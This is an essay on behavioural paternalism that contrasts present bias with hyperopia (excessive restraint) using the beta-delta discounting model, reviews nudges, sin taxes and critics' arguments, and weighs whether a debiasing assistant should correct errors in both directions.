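# Correcting impatience only, or excessive restraint as well, in paternalistic assistant design

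## Present bias, hyperopia and paternalistic correction

Behavioural paternalism is the practice of correcting predictable mistakes in people's choices for their own good. It grew out of behavioural economics, which studies how real decisions depart from those of a consistent, well-informed chooser. Its defenders want to help people by the people's own standards, which means helping smokers quit if they want to and leaving contented smokers more or less alone. Software designers have since taken up the idea. Small-scale examples include an app that locks a social-media feed during working hours and a chatbot that queries a third takeaway in one week. Most of this effort goes into stopping people from giving in to the moment, although people also make the opposite mistake of restraining themselves too much.

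Suppose a student decides on Wednesday to spend Saturday morning revising for an exam, but watches a series instead, even though the exam is still on. Suppose a lawyer also decides on Wednesday to take Saturday off and go walking with friends, but cancels the walk and goes to the office, even though no client has called. Both have abandoned their own plans without learning anything new.

The student shows *present bias*, which means giving immediate costs and benefits more weight than one does when planning ahead. The lawyer shows *hyperopia* (literally, long-sightedness), which means giving later benefits, or duty, more weight than one's own considered standard supports. One person can show both. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, point out that the same consumer may need self-control to stop smoking or oversleeping and also, in what they call "the opposite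 form of self-control", to take a holiday or go to a good restaurant. The direction of the error may depend more on the situation than on the person. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Future-present relationship insensitivity*, argue that people indulge too much when the future matters more than the present, and too little when it matters less.

### The weight on now

Ordinary impatience does not explain either Saturday. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of an experience for each period of delay. With δ at 0.9 a year, a pleasure worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes in one year and 81 if it comes in two. Someone who discounts like this may be very impatient, but never changes a plan merely because time has passed, because each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before it, no matter when they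 make the comparison.

The quasi-hyperbolic model, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in the 1960s and David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, adds a second number, β (beta), for everything that is not happening now:

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is a person's wellbeing now, u₁ is their wellbeing in the next period, and so on. Because β multiplies all later periods equally, it affects comparisons between today and a future date but does not affect comparisons between two future dates.

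The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate the effect with an example from common experience, not an experiment. If people are asked on February 1 whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, virtually everyone will pick the seven hours. But if they are asked again on the morning of April 1, most will put the work off. A β of 0.7 is enough to produce the switch, because eight hours of work two weeks away then weigh only as much as 5.6 hours today.

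A low δ alone cannot explain a noticeable preference for today over tomorrow, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias*. If someone cared just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow because of δ alone, the difference would compound daily, and they would value a year from now at about 0.026 of today. Nobody is that impatient over a year. A noticeable preference for today over tomorrow therefore suggests that people give the present special weight, which is usually represented by β.

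In the two Saturday examples, δ is set to 1, so only β changes the weight given to later benefits. The student has a β of 0.7 and must choose between a pleasure worth 6 on Saturday and a benefit worth 8 later. The lawyer has a β of 1.3 and must choose between a pleasure worth 10 on Saturday and a benefit worth 8 later.

| | On Wednesday, planning ahead | On Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Student (β = 0.7) | pleasure 4.2, benefit 5.6: plans to work | pleasure 6, benefit 5.6: relaxes |
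| Lawyer (β = 1.3) | pleasure 13, benefit 10.4: plans to rest | pleasure 10, benefit 10.4: works |

On Wednesday both outcomes lie in the future, so β scales them equally and the person prefers the larger one. On Saturday the pleasure is immediate, so it counts in full and β multiplies only the benefit. Both are measured in wellbeing, not money. O'Donoghue and Rabin insist on this because newcomers often apply the model to the dates of payments.

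More generally, when the later benefit is 8, the student gives in to any pleasure worth between 5.6 and 8, despite having planned to resist it. The lawyer refuses any pleasure worth between 8 and 10.4, despite having planned to take it. Outside those ranges, both do what they planned. An observer who sees only that the student is relaxing or the lawyer is working therefore learns very little, since either may be following the plan.

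Calling these departures errors requires a standard. The usual candidate is the *long-run criterion*, which evaluates a choice using the weights a person gives each period when none of the outcomes is immediate. In the model, this means setting β to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour this criterion but concede that economists have not agreed on one. By this measure, the student gave up 8 for 6 and the lawyer gave up 10 for 8, so each is worse off by 2.

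The values 0.7 and 1.3 are illustrative, and estimates of β vary widely with the method. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) had workers split a batch of dull tasks (counting the zeros in strings of sixteen digits) between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose once two days before the first Wednesday and again on the day itself. When workers knew their choice would take effect, the average β was 0.581. Under the standard laboratory procedure, in which each choice had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect, it was 1.009, which indicates no bias on average. A meta-analysis of effort experiments that Reddinger cites puts the average between 0.90 and 0.99. An average close to 1 could mean that hardly anyone is biased, or that some people have a β of 0.7 and equally many have a β of 1.3.

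### When β is above 1

The formal definition of present bias in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper caps the parameter β at 1. The cap is reasonable in a paper about procrastination and premature indulgence, but a designer who starts from it will have a model in which people either keep to their plans or give in, with no way to represent excessive restraint. Later economists have mostly dropped the cap. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), who study saving, require only that β be positive and call values above 1 "future bias". Reddinger also drops the cap, and adds that people on either side of 1 keep revising their plans, toward more enjoyment in the present if β is below 1 and toward less if it is above.

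Measuring β without the cap is simple in principle. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) gave people one block of choices between a payment today and a payment in a month, and another between a payment in a month and a payment in seven months. The second block contains no "today", so it measures δ. β is below 1 if people demand more for waiting from today than δ would predict, and above 1 if they demand less. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's pilot experiment in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* found evidence of both biases, as earlier studies had.

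That is weaker support for hyperopia than it looks, because someone with savings or a credit card can spend today whenever the payment arrives. Their choices between payments on different dates may therefore reveal nothing about when they want to consume. O'Donoghue and Rabin make this objection to money experiments in general, and it applies equally to a β of 1.3 and a β of 0.7.

Consumer research has found behaviour closer to the lawyer's. People who know that they give in to temptation sometimes restrict their own choices, for instance by joining a Christmas club that locks up their savings until December, but Kivetz and Simonson found people who committed themselves to indulgence instead. Offered a choice of lottery prizes, a good many of their respondents took a luxury such as a massage or a cruise over cash of equal or greater value, typically explaining that they would have spent the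 cash on necessities. They were more willing to choose the luxury when the prize was further off. Keinan and Kivetz write in *Repenting Hyperopia* that these consumers committed themselves to indulgence while its consequences were distant and reversed the decision once they were imminent. A β above 1 predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that β is above 1, because people also accept commitments for other reasons, such as the pleasure of looking forward to the cruise.

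Guilt also complicates detecting hyperopia from behaviour. Keinan and Kivetz attribute much of hyperopia to guilt, because at the moment of choice people give too much weight to the guilt of indulging and too little to the sense of missing out. But guilt is felt immediately. Suppose that taking Saturday off feels bad at first, at −3, and brings 10 later in rest and friendship, while working brings 6 later. Planning ahead, the lawyer compares 7 with 6 and chooses rest. With a β of 0.7 on the day, rest is worth −3 + 7 = 4 and work is worth 4.2, so the lawyer goes to the office. This is overwork with a β *below* 1, caused by avoiding a bad feeling now. A β above 1 is thus the simplest form of hyperopia but probably not the only one. The broader definition, which mentions duty, can include the guilty lawyer too.

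### Correcting the error

Economists have a standard argument for regulating harm to others. A driver who ignores the harm that exhaust fumes do to passers-by will drive too much, and a tax can correct this. They call such harm an externality. An *internality* is harm that people do to themselves at another time and ignore when choosing, as when someone who smokes at thirty damages the lungs they will have at sixty. The term fits the student better than the lawyer. In the worked example, the lawyer's loss falls on Saturday itself, when the lawyer is choosing, and the lawyer's mistake is to give the later gain too much weight. The lawyer imposes an internality in the strict sense only if overwork does harm later, for example through exhaustion or lapsed friendships.

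The paternalist's best-known tool is the *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or much changing their price. An employer who enrols new staff in a pension plan and lets them leave by ticking a box is nudging them to save. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler named the wider programme *libertarian paternalism*, which means steering people toward what would make them better off by their own judgment while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *Debiasing*, in the broad sense used here, is any intervention meant to bring a choice closer to the person's own standard, including nudges, reminders, plain questions and advice.

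*Asymmetric paternalism* is a close relative from the same period. Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, addressed readers who distrust paternalism, and proposed a test that such readers might accept. A policy is asymmetrically paternalistic if it brings large benefits to people who make errors and imposes little or no cost on people who do not. They put the test as a sum. Let a fraction p of people err and gain B each from the policy, let the rest lose C each, and let I be the cost of running the policy and ΔΠ the change in firms' profits. The policy is worth having if

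pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

In an invented example, if 40 percent of staff save too little and gain 50 each from automatic enrolment, the other 60 percent lose 5 each in bother, and the scheme costs 5 a head with no effect on profits, the net gain per head is 20 − 3 − 5 = 12. Because C, the loss to each person who does not err, is so small, even a sceptic who believes that few people err can tolerate the policy. The test is also a little more permissive than libertarian paternalism. It can allow a compulsory cooling-off period before a large purchase, which removes the option of buying at once but delays a settled buyer by only a few days.

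In Camerer and colleagues' account of asymmetric paternalism, the asymmetry is between people who err and people who do not, although the term could be misread as referring to the direction of the error. A policy that encouraged overworked lawyers to take their holidays would therefore qualify, provided that it placed almost no burden on contented workers.

The sum includes people who err and gain, and people who do not err and lose a little, but it omits people who err in the opposite direction. Suppose that 15 percent of the staff in the example already save more than they themselves would endorse, and that automatic enrolment makes this worse, at a loss of 100 each. The sum becomes 20 − 15 − 2.25 − 5, or −2.25, so a policy that looked harmless now does harm on balance. This result depends on the invented figures, but anyone who applies the test still has to ask whether the people who do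 not share the targeted error are free of error.

A designer can then choose between two policies. *One-directional debiasing* corrects only present bias, while *symmetric debiasing* looks for both present bias and hyperopia and corrects whichever it finds. If an assistant's prompts add 2.5 to the felt value of any later benefit, the student now weighs 8.1 against 6 on Saturday and gets to work, as planned. The lawyer weighs 12.9 against 10 and is even less inclined to take the walk. A third person, with a β of exactly 1, would rightly have chosen a pleasure of 10 over a later benefit of 8, but now weighs 10.5 against 10 and stays at the desk.

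A symmetric assistant would first have to find out what each of them had planned and still endorsed. It would then prompt the student to revise and the lawyer to go walking, and leave the third person alone. It would not need to push equally often in each direction. If nine out of ten of its users' real errors are skipped work, nine out of ten of its corrections should favour work.

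## Why behavioural paternalism mostly pushes toward patience

Behavioural economists rely mainly on four tools to help people with self-control: savings defaults, sin taxes, cooling-off periods and commitment contracts. All four could encourage either restraint or indulgence. An employer could book staff onto holidays by default, and a workaholic could sign a contract that fines them for cancelling a weekend away. But the people who propose these tools nearly always want to make others save, abstain or wait.

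### Which way the tools push

Automatic enrolment in a pension plan pushes people to save. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009), a critique of behavioural paternalism, sets out the two usual arguments for this policy. One is present bias, because spending is pleasant and filling in the enrolment form is tedious now, while the pension is decades away. The other is inertia, the tendency to stay with whatever arrangement one already has. Inertia can keep people out of a plan they would have liked to join, but it can also keep them in one that takes too much of their pay. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) answers that employees do reject a default that puts a lot into savings and leaves them too little now. This gives some protection against a badly chosen default, but less to people whose excessive caution makes the default look sensible to them.

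A sin tax raises the price of something that is pleasant now and harmful later, such as cigarettes or fatty food. The β-δ model gives its size. Suppose a doughnut will do 10 units of harm to the eater's later health. Planning ahead, the eater counts all 10, but at the counter, with a β of 0.7, the eater counts only 7. A tax worth 3 makes up the difference. In general,

tax = (1 − β) × later harm

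Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, reports that the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used this kind of reasoning to justify a tax of a dollar or more on each pack of cigarettes. For someone with a β of 1.3, who keeps refusing doughnuts they had planned to enjoy, the formula gives a tax of −3, which is a subsidy. Whitman, who opposes sin taxes, jokes that perhaps the government should subsidise Krispy Kreme, which is what the formula implies for this person. But a shop can't charge one customer 3 extra and pay 3 to the next, so a sin tax has to correct whichever error does more harm overall.

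Some cooling-off periods make people wait before a decision, as when a couple must let several days pass between getting a marriage licence and marrying. Others let people undo a decision, as when a buyer may return a new car within a few days. They are meant to protect people in a "hot" state, such as anger, fear or sexual arousal, from doing things they would not do when calm. Most of the examples involve buying or indulging, so delay usually means restraint. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that guilt is also a hot state that passes. By the same logic, a firm could ask its staff to wait a day before cancelling a holiday out of guilt.

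A commitment contract lets people make a future lapse expensive or impossible. Users can commit to indulgence as well as restraint, and some of Kivetz and Simonson's respondents committed in advance to a massage or a cruise. But the familiar commercial versions, such as slimming clubs, stop-smoking clinics and Christmas clubs, all promote restraint.

The nearest thing to an exception comes from the founders of libertarian paternalism, who proposed a push toward rest but did not diagnose excessive restraint. Rizzo and Whitman report that Sunstein and Thaler, in a 2003 law-review article, suggested longer paid holidays as the default in employment contracts, which employees could bargain away if they preferred the money. They also defended the American rule that employers must pay time-and-a-half for work beyond forty hours a week. Either policy might have kept the lawyer from working on Saturday.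 But their argument for changing the defaults was that the way a choice is presented changes what people pick, not that people give work too much weight. For example, employees may demand more pay to give up a week's holiday they already have than they would sacrifice to gain a week they lack. Rizzo and Whitman object that this inconsistency can't show which contract employees really want, and that wages would fall to pay for the extra holiday.

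Rizzo and Whitman remark in a footnote that "for some reason" the problem of weighting the future too heavily "is ignored". They are hostile critics, and they chose the five policy proposals they survey as illustrations, so their survey can't establish that nobody in the movement ever raised the problem. But Thaler and Sunstein's definition of an inferior choice, which Rizzo and Whitman quote, also suggests that it was overlooked. They define an inferior choice as roughly one that a fully informed person with perfect reasoning and "no lack of willpower" would not have made, which covers too little willpower but not too much.

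The examples, too, are mostly of impatience. Loewenstein and Haisley, in *The Economist as Therapist*, begin their defence of light-touch paternalism by listing apparent mistakes: Americans run up credit-card debt, gamble, take out payday loans, smoke, overeat and stop taking their heart medicine. The list includes people who keep their pension savings in low-yield investments, which may be overcautious, but nobody who saves, works or diets too much. Sunstein's examples of present bias are similar: people put off exercise and joining a pension plan, and go on smoking.

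### The long-run criterion cuts both ways

The formal theory does not share this lean. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion, which sets β to 1, judges a person's choices by

long-run wellbeing = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

One reason to prefer these weights is that people already use them for nearly all the comparisons they make, except those that involve today. Another is that people are calm when they plan but influenced by immediate temptation when they act.

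The criterion counts a β of 1.3 as an error, just as it does a β of 0.7. Like the student and the lawyer, people choose wrongly only when the immediate pleasure lies between the later benefit and β times that benefit, and they lose the difference between the pleasure and the benefit.

If pleasures of every size come along equally often, the average loss is proportional to (1 − β)², because a stronger bias both widens the range in which the person makes mistakes and makes the typical mistake worse. On this assumption, a β of 1.3 causes the same average loss as a β of 0.7, and a β of 0.9 causes only a ninth as much. A designer who followed the model would therefore worry about the size of the bias, regardless of its direction.

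The criterion can't detect a mistake in the plan itself. A second lawyer might decide every Wednesday to work on Saturday, and do so for ten years. This lawyer never departs from a plan and so has a β of 1. The criterion registers no error, even if the lawyer would say on reflection that the decade was a waste. This gap probably matters more for overcontrol than for impulsiveness, because people who restrain themselves too much often do it by planning. The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell raised the general point in 2009 that the long-run self may be the one in error.

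Rizzo and Whitman give three reasons to doubt that plans are wiser than the choices that overturn them. First, people may not see what a plan requires them to give up until the time comes to act. They cite the psychologist Daniel Read's example of a dieter who orders tiramisu after promising not to. The dieter may be weak, or may only now see how good the tiramisu looks. Second, Paul Glimcher and colleagues found that people discount a one-day delay just as steeply when the earliest reward on offer is sixty days away as when it is available today. Immediate temptation can't easily explain the steep discounting when every reward is so far away. Third, the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested that people look patient about the distant future because they barely notice the delay. Rewards in 101 and 111 days seem much the same, whereas rewards in 1 and 11 days do not.

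Together, these three points weaken the assumption that a plan is the more thoughtful judgment merely because the person made it earlier, but they don't make the momentary choice the better one. If the dieter has learned something at the restaurant, changing the order isn't present bias, and a sensible standard would allow for it. Glimcher's finding mostly counts against the simple β-δ model, which gives special weight to now rather than to the earliest available date.

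### Whose side to take

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *self-command* for the ways people try to control their own later behaviour. In the lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) wrote that people often behave as if two selves took turns in charge. This differs from an ordinary change of mood, in which someone who expects to want a film tonight books a hotel room with a television, whereas someone with a problem of self-command expects to want the film and so asks for a room without one. Schelling asked what other people should do when such a person asks for help in advance and then, when the time comes, asks them to stop.

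Schelling thought that in most familiar cases bystanders easily side with the planner. They take the car keys from a drunk friend, or pull someone out of bed who would otherwise be late for work. He found other cases harder. Not everyone sympathises with people trying to lose weight, and a daughter's fear of fat can grow into a phobia that her mother ought to oppose. Some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that it might be better to go on smoking than to keep trying.

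Schelling also doubted his own impartiality. He had explained the sleeper's refusal to get up as a failure to appreciate what being late would be like, and then asked whether the person who sets the alarm fully appreciates the discomfort of getting up. He thought so, but added, "I write only when I am awake". He also admitted that he likes other people to get their work done. These remarks help explain why paternalism leans toward patience. The people who write about it are planning when they write, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say, and much of other people's restraint is convenient for them.

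The economist Tyler Cowen argued against siding with the planner by default. In *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991), he divides a person into a rule-oriented self, which tries to impose regularity, and an impulsive self, which favours spontaneity. One of his two premises is that the impulsive self can plan. Most earlier writers had assumed it could not. The philosopher Jon Elster, for instance, held that the self that wants to stop drinking anticipates what the other self will do, while the self that wants to drink typically relies on short-term deception.

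Cowen's best counterexample is from the Second World War. The sociologist Robert Merton interviewed Americans who had pledged money for war bonds after hearing a radio appeal, and some said they had telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. They were binding themselves to act on an impulse. In one of Cowen's invented cases, an employee who wants to go on drinking might volunteer for projects that mean being on call at weekends, so that a camping trip without alcohol becomes hard to arrange. In another, someone with an overly rigid life might show off the rigidity in front of friends, hoping they will insist on a night out.

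The second premise is that the rule-oriented self can do harm. Neither self fully takes account of the other's interests, so either can harm the other. A person may focus so much on a goal that they overlook the harm the rule does them. Cowen also speculates that people inherited a tendency to follow rules, and apply it even where they would do better to think. Cowen therefore generally wants a balance between the two selves, but grants that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may need the rules to win. Too strict a regime can also defeat its own purpose, because a dieter who never cheats may eventually give up the diet.

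This conclusion doesn't strictly need the first premise, since even a self that can't plan could suffer from too many rules. But the premise makes the impulsive self harder to dismiss, because if people can plan carefully for spontaneity, wanting it isn't simply a lapse in their thinking. A decade later, Kivetz and Simonson's respondents committed themselves to luxuries, much as Cowen's argument would suggest.

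The second premise has weaker support. By Cowen's own account, it rests on argument and anecdote, not a review of the psychological evidence. The main case is Immanuel Kant, who according to a biographer planned his day to the minute and on his evening walk took care not to sweat or breathe through his mouth. Kant had his servant wake him at five, with orders never to let him sleep longer however much he pleaded. Cowen sees a neurosis in this, and the biographer did describe a "painful anxiety" behind the rules. But Kant also boasted that in thirty years the servant had never had to wake him twice. The anecdote is not enough to tell whether his regime was overcontrol or endorsed discipline, meaning restraint that a person supports on informed reflection even when it is unpleasant.

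### Two-way harm and the choice of weights

Whitman reaches a similar position by drawing on Ronald Coase's 1960 article on externalities. Coase observed that restricting an airport's flights to protect nearby residents from noise harms the airport and its passengers. Who should give way therefore depends on which harm is greater and who can avoid it more cheaply, not simply on who makes the noise. The residents might be able to soundproof their houses for less than the cost of the cancelled flights.

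Whitman applies this to the two selves. Someone who eats a Twinkie harms their later self, but someone who bans ice cream from the house, or flushes their cigarettes down the toilet, harms the self who would have enjoyed them. "Perhaps we should tax weight-loss clinics," Whitman writes. He presents misers and workaholics as people whose long-run selves win too often. This usefully extends the idea of an internality, which did not quite fit the lawyer who cancels a walk on the day. The extended idea fits someone who fills every Saturday with work months in advance without thinking about what those Saturdays will be like.

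Whitman accuses internality theorists of taking sides with the long-run self. This charge is only partly fair to the long-run criterion, which gives full weight to present pleasure, so the student's series counts for 6 on Saturday and the lawyer's walk counts for 10. Coase recommends comparing the two harms, as the criterion does, and in the lawyer's case the comparison favours the walk. The remaining dispute is over why anyone should use those weights.

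Whitman has a better argument on this point. Suppose someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. One way to make this person consistent is to set β to 1, so that they always wait for the $110. Another is to apply β to every period of delay, not only the first, so that they always take the $100. Both remove the inconsistency, so inconsistency alone is no reason to prefer the patient correction.

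However, applying β to every period gives strange results if the periods are short. If the student weighted a pleasure by a factor of 0.7 for each day of delay, a pleasure thirty days away would count for less than 1/40,000 as much as the same pleasure today. With a daily factor of 1.3 for the lawyer, it would count for about 2,600 times as much. Hardly anyone would accept either set of weights on reflection.

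The objection loses its force over longer periods. Rizzo and Whitman describe someone who values next year at 0.8 of this year, and each year after that at 0.9 of the year before. Applying 0.8 to every year would be impatient but liveable. They add that people's discounting seems to change gradually with distance in time, so a paternalist has a range of rates to choose from. Unless the paternalist always picks the most patient rate, some choices will count as too patient.

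Another reply to Whitman is that the two selves' choices do not always deserve equal weight. The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who model addiction, look for choices made while something was impairing the person's decision. If the sight of a cigarette sets off a craving that overwhelms a smoker's sense of the consequences, an observer has reason to discount the choice to smoke and rely on the smoker's other choices. The reason is the impairment, whether or not the choice favoured the present.

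In principle, the same test could discount a decision to cancel a holiday in a panic about work. But the test requires independent evidence that something went wrong in the person's thinking. Bernheim and Rangel concede, in a passage that Rizzo and Whitman quote, that if the addict really consists of two selves, then "our use of cold preferences as a welfare standard is arbitrary".

Whitman also argues that people bargain with themselves before any paternalist intervenes. They may adopt a *personal rule*, under which one lapse counts as evidence about all later ones. A smoker who has just quit refuses a single cigarette because it would predict many more. Other rules allow for pleasure, such as ignoring a diet on holiday or setting aside a fixed sum for gambling. Whitman acknowledges that rules based on fear of setting a precedent often become too rigid.

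Taxing a treat without accounting for the bargains people make with themselves can push them too far. Suppose a Twinkie is worth $5 to the present self and does $4 of damage later. It is worth eating, because the future self would offer another treat worth at most $4 for skipping it. A $1.50 tax lowers the Twinkie's value to the present self to $3.50, so the present self accepts an offer between $3.50 and $4 and doesn't eat it. The tax has caused excessive restraint in someone who had no problem before. This argument holds only if people bargain with themselves fairly efficiently, and Whitman concedes that the case for the tax is stronger where they can't.

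### What people say about their own choices

Claire Hill, a law professor, doubts that the regret people often feel after overeating is a reason to side with the planner. In *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007), she argues that regret can be "cheap sentiment", as when someone who ate a lot of rich cheese yesterday expresses regret today to feel like a person who cares about their health. Even sincere regret depends on when people are asked. Hill relies on Keinan and Kivetz's finding that people regret indulgence soon afterwards but come to regret restraint as the years pass.

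The two points are in tension. If regret over yesterday's cheese can be easy sentiment, so can regret over a holiday not taken twenty years ago, when the work it would have displaced is long forgotten. Hill needs only the negative conclusion that regret gives no automatic priority to the future self, and the evidence supports that. Proving that the restraint was a mistake would require more evidence.

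Sunstein replies to critics of this kind that paternalists should use the person's own judgment. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he says that he and Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which helps people get where they already want to go. This test does not favour patience. If the lawyer would say on reflection that cancelling the walk was a mistake, a nudge toward the walk passes. The test may also identify mistaken plans, which the long-run criterion misses, because a person can judge a plan as well as a departure from it.

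Sunstein had already defended present pleasure at some length in the 2013 lectures. He says that people enjoy their lives because of fast, emotional thinking, which psychologists often call System 1. He mocks overzealous paternalists by imagining a pension plan called "Suffer Now, Celebrate When You're Almost Dead" that automatically takes 51 percent of pay. These are warnings against paternalists who demand too much restraint, and they offer no guidance on what to do about people who would gladly sign up for such a plan and who may need help to enjoy anything before they retire.

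Hill's question about timing also applies to Sunstein's test. The lawyer might approve of working on Saturday morning, feel proud of it that night and regret it at sixty. The phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open which of these judgments counts. In the lectures, Sunstein appeals to what people see, or would see "after reflection", as serious errors, and he accepts that the real difficulty is finding out what they do or would want. Requiring reflection rules out snap judgments, but a thoughtful person can still change their mind between forty and sixty.

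### Costs, profits and other people's interests

Someone who accepts a symmetric standard can still think that impatience deserves most of the attention because it is more common, does more damage and attracts sellers who profit from it. Loewenstein and Haisley give some evidence of the damage. They cite an estimate that smoking, overeating, alcohol abuse and other behaviours that people could change cause nearly a third of deaths in the United States. Nearly half of patients prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs after a heart attack stop taking them within a year. Many families spend 10 to 15 percent of their monthly pay on payday loans.

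These are large harms, but the figures do not show how much of the behaviour is a mistake by the person's own standard. Some people who overeat are trading flavour against longevity, as a critic quoted by Hill puts it. The figures also capture the harms of impatience better than those of excessive restraint, because banks and hospitals record debts and heart attacks, while nobody records cancelled walks. Cowen says that workaholics may develop costly health problems, but gives no numbers.

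The point about sellers is more persuasive. Sunstein argues that firms that decline to exploit their customers' errors sometimes lose out to rivals that do. His examples include credit cards, mortgages and mobile phones. Cowen describes the same pressures, such as shops that lead customers past tempting displays and dealers who offer luxuries on easy credit, but thinks they may sometimes do good. An advertisement that weakens self-discipline could help someone who has too much of it.

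If Cowen is right, the market already pushes people toward indulgence, and paternalists might reasonably concentrate on pushing back. But Cowen is not sure that the market's push would work. A person who can no longer resist free chocolates at the shopping centre may make up for it with a punishing exercise routine in the evenings.

Some sellers encourage restraint. Cowen notes that banks want people to save, and that gyms and makers of nicotine gum want their customers to put long-run goals ahead of immediate impulses. Society may also gain from hard work and saving, even when the people doing them would be happier with less of both. Kant's strict routine, for example, may have harmed him while benefiting his readers. These interests help explain why restraint has so many supporters, but a benefit to others is not a paternalistic reason to encourage it.

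The practical defence works best for policies that have to treat everyone alike. A government can't set a different cigarette tax for each smoker, so it has to go by what most smokers get wrong and how badly. But a friend deals with one person at a time. The friend may have reason to suspect indulgence first, because most people err that way, but that would be a poor reason to urge the lawyer back to the office.

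### Correct both errors, or correct neither

These critics mostly don't want the help offered to smokers extended to workaholics. Whitman concludes that governments should leave problems of self-control to the people who have them. Some people restrain themselves too little and others too much, and a uniform policy that helps one group may make things worse for the other. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that policymakers lack the knowledge to make paternalism reliably beneficial. Cowen recommends a better balance between the selves but proposes no policy to achieve it.

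Hill takes a third position, accepting the paternalists' policies but rejecting their reasoning. Hill supports the policies because somebody has to choose a default, taxpayers often pay for the injuries of motorcyclists who ride without helmets, and people sometimes want help resisting temptation. Hill also appeals to a shared belief that investing in the future is better than consuming everything now. That belief explicitly favours patience, so a government that acted on it would have no reason to help the lawyer.

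The critics' arguments are therefore not enough to justify symmetric debiasing. If no self has any claim to priority, nobody can say that the student was wrong to watch the series or that the lawyer was wrong to go to the office. Calling both of them mistaken requires a standard that both have failed to meet, such as the long-run criterion or "as judged by themselves". A designer who adopts either standard can reject one-directional debiasing as arbitrary, but one who rejects every such standard has no grounds for correcting anyone.

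Even with a standard, someone who corrects both errors has to know which one a person is making, and a wrong guess pushes that person in the harmful direction. Rizzo and Whitman support their doubts about outsiders' judgement with a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who asked people to value things they had bought for themselves and things others had given them. For each dollar spent, people valued their own purchases 10 to 18 percent more than the gifts. Rizzo and Whitman reason that if friends and relatives choose this badly, a legislator will hardly do better.

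Two details make the study less discouraging for anyone who advises one person at a time. Partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the recipients did themselves, which suggests that knowing someone well can make up much of the difference. The gifts were also things like sweaters, books and CDs, which involve no conflict between now and later, so no self-control problem distorted the recipients' own choices. Rizzo and Whitman themselves accept that a paternalist's theoretical knowledge could be useful to an individual as advice, which the person can compare with what they know about their own life and is free to ignore.

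## How common excessive restraint is

Nobody seems to have counted the people who restrain themselves more than they would endorse. A proper count would record what each person planned, what they did, and what they still approved of after thinking it over. The available estimates rely on indirect signs, such as what people regret, how they choose between sooner and later rewards, and whether they will restrict their own future choices, but all of these signs also appear in people who have made no mistake.

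### Regret about work and pleasure

Hill relied on a finding from several studies by Keinan and Kivetz that regret shifts from indulgence to restraint over time. In one study, Keinan and Kivetz asked 31 airport travellers and 32 park visitors to describe an occasion when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week, and others a choice from at least five years earlier. The researchers also told each person whether to recall choosing work or pleasure. Everyone then rated their present regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

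| Average regret | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the regret is mild. Even the highest average, 3.4, is below the middle of the scale, and each average comes from only about sixteen people. Keinan and Kivetz later gave students a similar task. The students again regretted choosing work more when the choice was old (2.5) than when it was recent (1.4). Their regret about choosing pleasure was 2.2 for old choices and 2.8 for recent ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Among old choices, they regretted work only slightly more than pleasure.

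In another of their studies, 69 students at an American university thought back, a week after winter break, either to that break or to the one a year earlier. They rated six statements from 1 to 5. Three of the statements expressed a wish to have indulged more ("I should have traveled more"), and three a wish to have studied, worked or saved more. Keinan and Kivetz subtracted the average for the second set from the average for the first, so a positive score means more regret about restraint than about indulgence. The score was −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the one a year earlier.

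The students also rated their regret directly on a scale from 1 (too little self-control) to 7 (too much), with 4 as neutral. The averages were 3.6 for last week's break and 4.2 for last year's, so students looking back a year were close to neutral on average. Keinan and Kivetz found stronger regret about restraint in 24 alumni at a reunion, who were recalling college breaks from forty years before.

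Their explanation is that guilt about indulging fades, while the sense of having missed out lasts or grows. In Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz described the guilt as "immediate and intense but short-lived". Among the travellers and park visitors, average guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for last week's choices and 1.7 for those at least five years old. The feeling of missing out after choosing work was 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones. When people judged other people's choices, guilt usually showed a clear decline, but the sense of missing out stayed roughly level.

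Keinan and Kivetz also checked whether guilt and the feeling of missing out could account for the effect of time on regret. In most of their tests, time explained much less of the regret once they controlled for these feelings. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they randomly assigned people to think about recent or distant choices but did not assign anyone to feel guilty. People also rated their guilt and regret minutes apart, and may have been reporting much the same feeling twice.

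Keinan and Kivetz dealt more convincingly with a rival explanation. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that people at first regret things they did, and later regret things they failed to do. If restraint just means not doing something, this pattern alone should make regret about it grow over time. Keinan and Kivetz therefore mostly compared one action with another, such as working and going to a party. In the winter-break study they compared two sets of omissions, such as not travelling and not studying.

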